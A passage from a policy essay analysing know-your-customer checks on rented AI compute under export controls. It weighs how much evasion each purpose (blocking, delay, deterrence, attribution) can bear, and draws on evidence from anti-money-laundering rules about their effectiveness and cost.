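A government could avoid some of these costs by deciding which purpose it cares about most and collecting only the data that purpose needs.

| Purpose | Data needed | Data it can mostly do without |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Verified identity, owners and ultimate parent | Long login histories |
| Delay | None, if the rule simply sets a waiting period | Identity papers and login histories |
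| Deterrence | Signed statements, proof that the provider checked them, and enough records to trace offenders | Detailed histories of customers nobody suspects |
| Attribution | Payments, logins with times, and usage, kept long enough for an investigation | Passport copies for most customers |

A government interested only in attribution could require providers to keep their existing billing and login records for, say, a year. This would spare customers passport checks and cost small providers relatively little. But it would not reassure dissidents, because login records can reveal where they live and when they were online.

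For blocking, providers could collect identity papers only from accounts above a certain size. If 200 of a provider's million accounts are that large, a thief who breaks in gets 200 sets of papers instead of a million. An outside company could also check the papers and tell the provider only whether the customer passed, although a breach at that company could expose customers of many providers.

Early warning needs less personal data than any kind of identity check. The six-monthly figures that Heim and Egan proposed would show how much compute each region rents, without naming anyone.

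These savings shrink when a government wants the same check to serve several purposes. A provider that deletes passport copies once customers pass the check protects lawful customers from having those copies stolen, and it can still block restricted buyers. But if a passport later turns out to be forged, prosecutors will have lost the best evidence that the customer lied.

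## Whether common evasion defeats the scheme

A skeptic could say that none of these conflicts matter much, because buyers get around customer checks all the time. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Restricted buyers commonly evade customer checks.
2. A check that buyers commonly evade fails at its purpose.
3. So customer checks on compute fail.

Common evasion does not necessarily defeat the scheme, because a check that buyers often evade can still delay, deter or identify them. Whether evasion is common also depends on what one counts.

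### What "common" counts

Suppose 100 restricted buyers want to rent a large cluster. Sixty never try, providers refuse 10, and 30 manage to rent one. A skeptic can correctly say that evasion succeeded in 75 percent of attempts (30 of 40), and a supporter of the check can correctly say that 70 of the 100 buyers went without a cluster.

Neither figure measures compute. If the 30 who got in wanted 90 percent of the compute that all 100 wanted, the check withheld only 10 percent. If the 30 were mostly small companies and together wanted 20 percent, it withheld 80 percent.

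The check may not have stopped all 70 buyers who went without a cluster, since some of the 60 who never tried may have lacked the money. If 50 buyers would have rented a cluster had there been no check, then the check kept out 20 of them.

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Buyers who tried and got in | 75% |
| Applications that succeeded, if each of the 40 buyers applied three times | 25% |
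| All interested buyers who got in | 30% |
| Buyers kept out, as a share of those who would have rented without a check | 40% |
| Compute withheld, if the 30 wanted 90% of it | 10% |

Nobody can fill in this table for real compute providers, because the known cases are only the ones that investigators caught. Six known evaders could mean 30 in total if investigators catch one in five, or 300 if they catch one in 50. The ones they catch are probably more careless than the rest, so known cases make evasion look clumsier than it is. News coverage, however, makes evasion look more successful than it is, because a provider that turns away a front company seldom makes the news.

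There are other reasons to think evasion is easy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes chip exporters' customer checks as mostly collecting documents and information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls rely on someone being able to verify the user after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. The paper appeared in April, before the November rule made overseas data centers responsible for checking their customers.

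The skeptic is therefore probably right that a determined buyer can often get past paperwork. But the weakness of the checks does not show how often buyers evade them. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China does not show this either, because it does not count chips that a company rents in Malaysia under a false name.

### How much evasion each purpose can bear

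Whether common evasion defeats blocking depends on what the government wants to prevent. If it wants to limit a country's total compute, it can accept some evasion, because when buyers with 10 percent of the demand get in, the check still withholds the other 90 percent. If it fears what any single buyer might do, it can accept almost none. With 20 such buyers, each with a 5 percent chance of getting in, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). To lower that to 10 percent, the government would have to cut each buyer's chance to about half a percent.

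Delay can work even if every buyer eventually gets access. In the earlier model of a buyer's payoff, the buyer always succeeded but lost much of what it hoped to gain. Delay is weakened most by evasion that a buyer can reuse. If a front company takes four months to set up and then rents clusters for three years, the buyer loses those four months only once. Phishers, by contrast, face the small hurdles in the INFERMAL study each time they register a new domain name.

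Deterrence depends on what happens after a buyer gets past the checks. If 80 percent of the buyers who try to evade a scheme succeed, but the authorities later punish half of those, a buyer who tries has a 40 percent chance of punishment. If only 30 percent succeed under a stricter scheme and the authorities punish a tenth of them, the chance is 3 percent. A buyer who fears prison has more reason to stay away from the first scheme, even though it is easier to evade. Evasion hurts deterrence most when everyone in the industry knows about it and nobody punishes it.

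Attribution can still work if identity checks fail completely. If all 30 successful buyers used false names, but payment records led investigators to 20 of them, the scheme would have identified two-thirds of the people who evaded it.

The type of evasion can matter more than the amount. If a Chinese company openly rents Chinese-made chips from a foreign provider that the rule does not cover, it undermines blocking because it gets its compute. But American providers still face the same penalties if they serve the company, and its real name is on the contract. A false identity good enough to survive an investigation does more damage to attribution, even if only a few buyers have one, because the records lead to the wrong person. The real buyer then has little reason to fear punishment.

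| Purpose | Evasion it can bear | Most damaging kind | Less damaging kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Almost none if one buyer can do the harm, more if the aim is to limit total compute | Any route to enough good chips, including an open sale abroad | A false identity that gets only a small cluster |
| Delay | Every buyer can get in, if getting in takes months | A front company or reseller that buyers can use repeatedly | A disguise that takes months to prepare and works once |
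| Deterrence | Most buyers can get in, if the authorities later punish many of them | Well-known evasion that goes unpunished | An openly foreign provider outside the rule |
| Attribution | Every buyer can give a false name, if other records identify them | A false identity that survives an investigation | A false name with a traceable payment |

A commonly evaded check therefore fails at blocking when a single buyer could do the harm, but it does not always fail.

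### The most dangerous buyers

The skeptic's better objection is that a check may mostly stop the buyers officials worry about least and miss the ones who matter most. An intelligence service can supply convincing documents, real offices and people with clean records, and it can wait. A small company that wants cheap chips can do little of this.

Suppose that five dangerous buyers among the 100 account for 90 percent of the harm officials fear, and that the check stops 80 percent of the ordinary buyers but only 10 percent of the dangerous ones. It then stops about 77 of the 100 buyers but prevents only 17 percent of the harm. An agency that reported only the number of buyers stopped would look very successful. The check might even help the dangerous buyers a little, because the chips that providers refuse to rent to the ordinary buyers remain available to the dangerous ones.

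This objection applies to every purpose of the checks. An intelligence service is hard to punish and knows how to keep its name out of payment records. The checks may not even delay a service that keeps front companies ready.

Stopping careless buyers leaves investigators more time for the others, but how much this helps depends on whether dangerous buyers attract as much suspicion as ordinary ones. Suppose they do, and investigators examine 20 buyers chosen at random. If all 100 buyers got in, the investigators would examine one dangerous buyer on average. With the check in place, about 19 ordinary buyers and 4.5 dangerous ones remain, so the investigators would examine nearly four dangerous buyers. But skilled evaders attract less suspicion than ordinary buyers, so the real gain could be close to zero.

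A better reply is that the buyers who want the most compute are not always good at hiding. Tencent and Alibaba, for example, have auditors and thousands of employees, and they discuss their computing needs with investors. If buyers like these are among the 70 who go without, the check withholds far more than 10 percent of the compute. An intelligence service that only wants to run a model for hacking is much better at hiding, but a check on large clusters would not affect it anyway, because it needs few chips and can often download an open model.

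Neither reply applies to a state-backed project that needs a very large cluster and has its government's help in hiding it. The skeptic is right about that buyer, which identity checks alone are unlikely to stop. A government trying to stop it would need another way to find out where large numbers of chips are and who is using them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for building such controls into the hardware.

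### The record of anti-money-laundering rules

Rules against money laundering (making criminal money look lawful) are the longest-running test of how customer checks perform when people often evade them. The United States has had such rules since 1970, and most other countries adopted them after 1990.

The authorities intercept very little criminal money. The United Nations estimated in 2011 that they seized 0.2 percent of it worldwide, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, put the figure for Europe at 1.1 percent in 2016, according to the New Zealand financial news site interest.co.nz. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, concluded that anti-money-laundering policy had an impact of less than 0.1 percent on criminal finances and cost more than 100 times what it recovered. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his figures: about $3 billion intercepted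 each year out of $3 trillion, at a cost to businesses of more than $300 billion.

Officials usually blame banks for carrying out the rules badly. Pol calls this "a convenient fiction" and suspects that the basic design is at fault. He also complains that the policy's supporters never set measurable targets for reducing crime, so they could keep repairing the system without finding out whether it worked.

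Pol admits that the data are poor and his findings cannot be definitive. His $3 billion looks low beside newer US figures. The criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, used bank reports to help seize $8.2 billion, apparently over three years (IRS, 2025). That is about $2.7 billion a year from one agency, although courts do not let the government keep everything it seizes. The $3 trillion is also a rough estimate, and it includes money that never needs laundering. Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, summarizes research showing that drug dealers often take cash and spend it on more drugs and everyday expenses. But even if the amount intercepted were tripled and the total halved, the share intercepted would be only 0.6 percent.

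A more serious problem is that the amount intercepted measures only one kind of success. When a bank refuses a launderer an account, the launderer keeps the money, so the refusal adds nothing to that amount. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) point out in *No Country for Dirty Money?* that the estimates also leave out criminals who give up or have to use more expensive methods.

Nazzari and Reuter's *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025) reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive, which counts against delay and deterrence as well as blocking. Fines do not seem to deter large banks much. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarizes the review, notes that regulators have fined virtually every large American and Western European bank, and that the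 fines either raised the banks' share prices or had no effect on them. After the Bank of Boston case, banks learned to file reports, but many still took launderers' money.

When Nazzari and Reuter presented their paper in the Bahamas, Jeremy Weil, vice-president of the Financial Action Task Force, replied that the anti-money-laundering system was still a work in progress. Another objection was that nobody knows how much laundering there would be without the rules. The lack of evidence may partly reflect how hard laundering is to measure, and Sharman notes that Nazzari and Reuter considered any verdict tentative.

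Fracassi and colleagues tried to supply the missing comparison. The Financial Action Task Force assesses each country about once every ten years, on a preset schedule, and countries make over 85 percent of their improvements during the three-year assessment period. The researchers compared countries under assessment with countries awaiting their turn. Assessment increased the detection of money-laundering cases by 31 percent but had no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years.

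The study suggests that stronger rules help the authorities find launderers, but it provides no evidence that the rules reduce other crime. The study may have missed an effect, because crime data are unreliable and four years may be too short. The increase in detection may overstate the benefit, since a government expecting inspectors has a reason to bring more cases.

The comparison between money laundering and compute is weak on scale, because criminals can divide money into small sums, move it through millions of accounts or keep it in cash, whereas a large training run is hard to split up. Interception rates could therefore be much higher for compute. The comparison holds better for the behavior of companies, since banks and data centers can both profit from customers they should refuse. It also holds for substitutes, since restricted buyers could use Chinese chips to avoid the checks,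 as drug dealers use cash.

### How often investigators use bank reports

Nazzari and Reuter did find evidence that the system helps enforce the law against criminal enterprises. American banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that lets investigators search them.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six law enforcement agencies for its report *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). About 72 percent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, and 59 percent had used them to start or assist new ones. Of that 59 percent, 47 percent said they could not generally have obtained the same information another way, 33 percent said they could have but less efficiently, 7 percent said they had an equally good alternative, and the rest did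 not know. So about 28 percent of everyone surveyed had used bank reports to start or assist a new case and thought the information was generally unavailable elsewhere.

The IRS's figures are higher. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that 88.6 percent of the criminal cases the IRS opened that year had at least one bank report or similar filing about the main subject, but only 11.7 percent of its investigations began with such a filing. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to these filings ranged from 15 percent for international terrorism to 48 percent for organized drug crime.

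These figures show that investigators often find a report, but they don't show that the report solved the case. Banks must report every large cash transaction, however innocent, and they filed 21.5 million such reports in 2025. Two-thirds of the main subjects in new IRS cases had one on file, but many owners of restaurants and car dealerships would have one whether or not they had evaded taxes. A bank may also file a report because an investigator has already asked about the customer.

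The IRS also cites a 97.3 percent conviction rate for cases with related filings. To show that the filings made a difference, it would need to give the rate for similar cases without them. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found a similar problem across the government. In 2022, 86 percent of convictions in closed investigations by the federal drug task forces involved the use of bank reports, but there was no complete government-wide data on outcomes.

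The 11.7 percent of cases that began with a filing are better evidence that filings make a difference, because the IRS might not have opened them without one. But these cases involve few people. In 2022 courts sentenced 267 defendants in IRS cases that started this way, while banks and other businesses filed 4.3 million reports of suspicious activity. That is about one defendant for every 16,000 reports, although other agencies use the reports too.

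Investigators' opinions are weaker evidence. In 2025, 91 percent of the roughly 1,400 users who answered FinCEN's survey found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that a low response rate may make the results less useful, and GAO found that only 2 to 10 percent of users had answered its earlier surveys. Even a good survey could mislead. German investigators also thought stored telephone records were indispensable, but researchers found no change in the share of crimes solved when investigators didn't have them.

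Some police agencies can search the database directly and others cannot, so a better test would compare an agency's results before and after it got access with those of agencies still waiting. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that agencies request access just when they are expanding their work on financial crime.

Pol's figures and the government's are compatible, because a system can miss more than 99 percent of criminal money and still give investigators useful records about people they already suspect. Only a small share of IRS cases begin with a report, so records on compute customers may also be of little use until a tip, a leaked message or a newly released model gives investigators a reason to look at them.

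### What the checks cost

Fracassi and colleagues cite estimates that anti-money-laundering rules directly cost $200 billion to $400 billion a year worldwide. At the 11 American banks that GAO studied in 2020, the cost ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million a year. It was about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of the cost on average, and reporting suspicious and other activity for 28 percent.

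A scheme for large compute customers would cost far less than banks pay. If it covered 500 customers, and each needed a $20,000 check and $100,000 of monitoring a year, providers would spend $60 million annually. These figures are illustrative, but even if they are ten times too low, the total would be a tiny fraction of the banks' spending. Renting 758 H200s costs about $20 million a year, so checking and monitoring a customer of that size would add about 0.6 percent to its bill.

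A cheap check can be worth having even if it often fails. If a government valued keeping one restricted buyer out of such a cluster at $20 million, the scheme would pay for itself by stopping three buyers a year. Anti-money-laundering rules have to achieve much more to justify their cost.

The cost of lost business may be much larger than the cost of checking. The $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that AIAIAI.FYI reports as delayed or canceled since the November rule is about 200 times the $60 million above. The rule was meant to cause some of that loss, but the rest may come from companies refusing business that is still legal. Sharman describes how banks similarly dropped whole classes of customers, such as companies that transfer migrants' wages, to avoid fines.

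Stricter rules can also attract business. Fracassi and colleagues found that in the four years after an assessment, a country's trade fell by 3.7 percent but foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent. Investors may have thought the country had become safer. Compute providers with good checks might likewise gain business if customers came to trust them, but there is no comparable evidence for compute providers.

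### An indicator for each purpose

One problem with anti-money-laundering policy is that people disagree about its goal. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) describes asking European officials what the goal is and getting answers that range from fighting drug crime to complying with the international recommendations themselves. Sharman reports that after more than 30 years of these rules, compliance specialists still wanted the authorities to state the goals more precisely. A government could avoid this problem with compute by choosing a measure of success for each purpose before it judges the scheme.

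| Purpose | Indicator | What exists for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Share of disguised test buyers that at least one provider with enough chips accepts | A method from banking, but no well-known results for compute |
| Delay | Extra months that restricted buyers wait for 1,000 connected chips, compared with lawful buyers | Only a rough total of delayed and canceled business |
| Deterrence | Fall in the share of providers willing to serve a disguised buyer after a publicized penalty, compared with providers outside the rule | Counts of prosecutions, which measure enforcement |
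| Attribution | Share of test accounts whose real users investigators can name within 90 days | Many of the records, but no well-known success rate |

Researchers could test blocking by adapting the method in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), for which Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent banks and other financial firms requests for anonymous access.

Researchers could measure delay fairly easily if providers shared the dates when customers first requested a cluster and first used one. They could measure deterrence with the repeated shell-company experiment suggested earlier.

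To test attribution, a government could run drills in which one team rents compute under cover and a second tries to identify the first from records that providers already keep. Investigators could also answer GAO's question of whether they could have found the same information elsewhere.

Checks on real customers could also supply some of the evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that chip exporters submit a standard form to BIS confirming that they have screened the customer, verified its owners and resolved any warning signs. If data centers did the same, BIS would know how many customers they had checked and could count how many later turned out to be restricted buyers. The count would leave out restricted buyers who were never discovered.

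Test buyers avoid that problem because the testers know exactly how many they sent, but the results would be rough. If 10 of 40 test buyers got in, the estimated success rate would be 25 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Sending 400 would reduce the margin to about four points, but few companies rent out large clusters, and they would soon recognize the testers.
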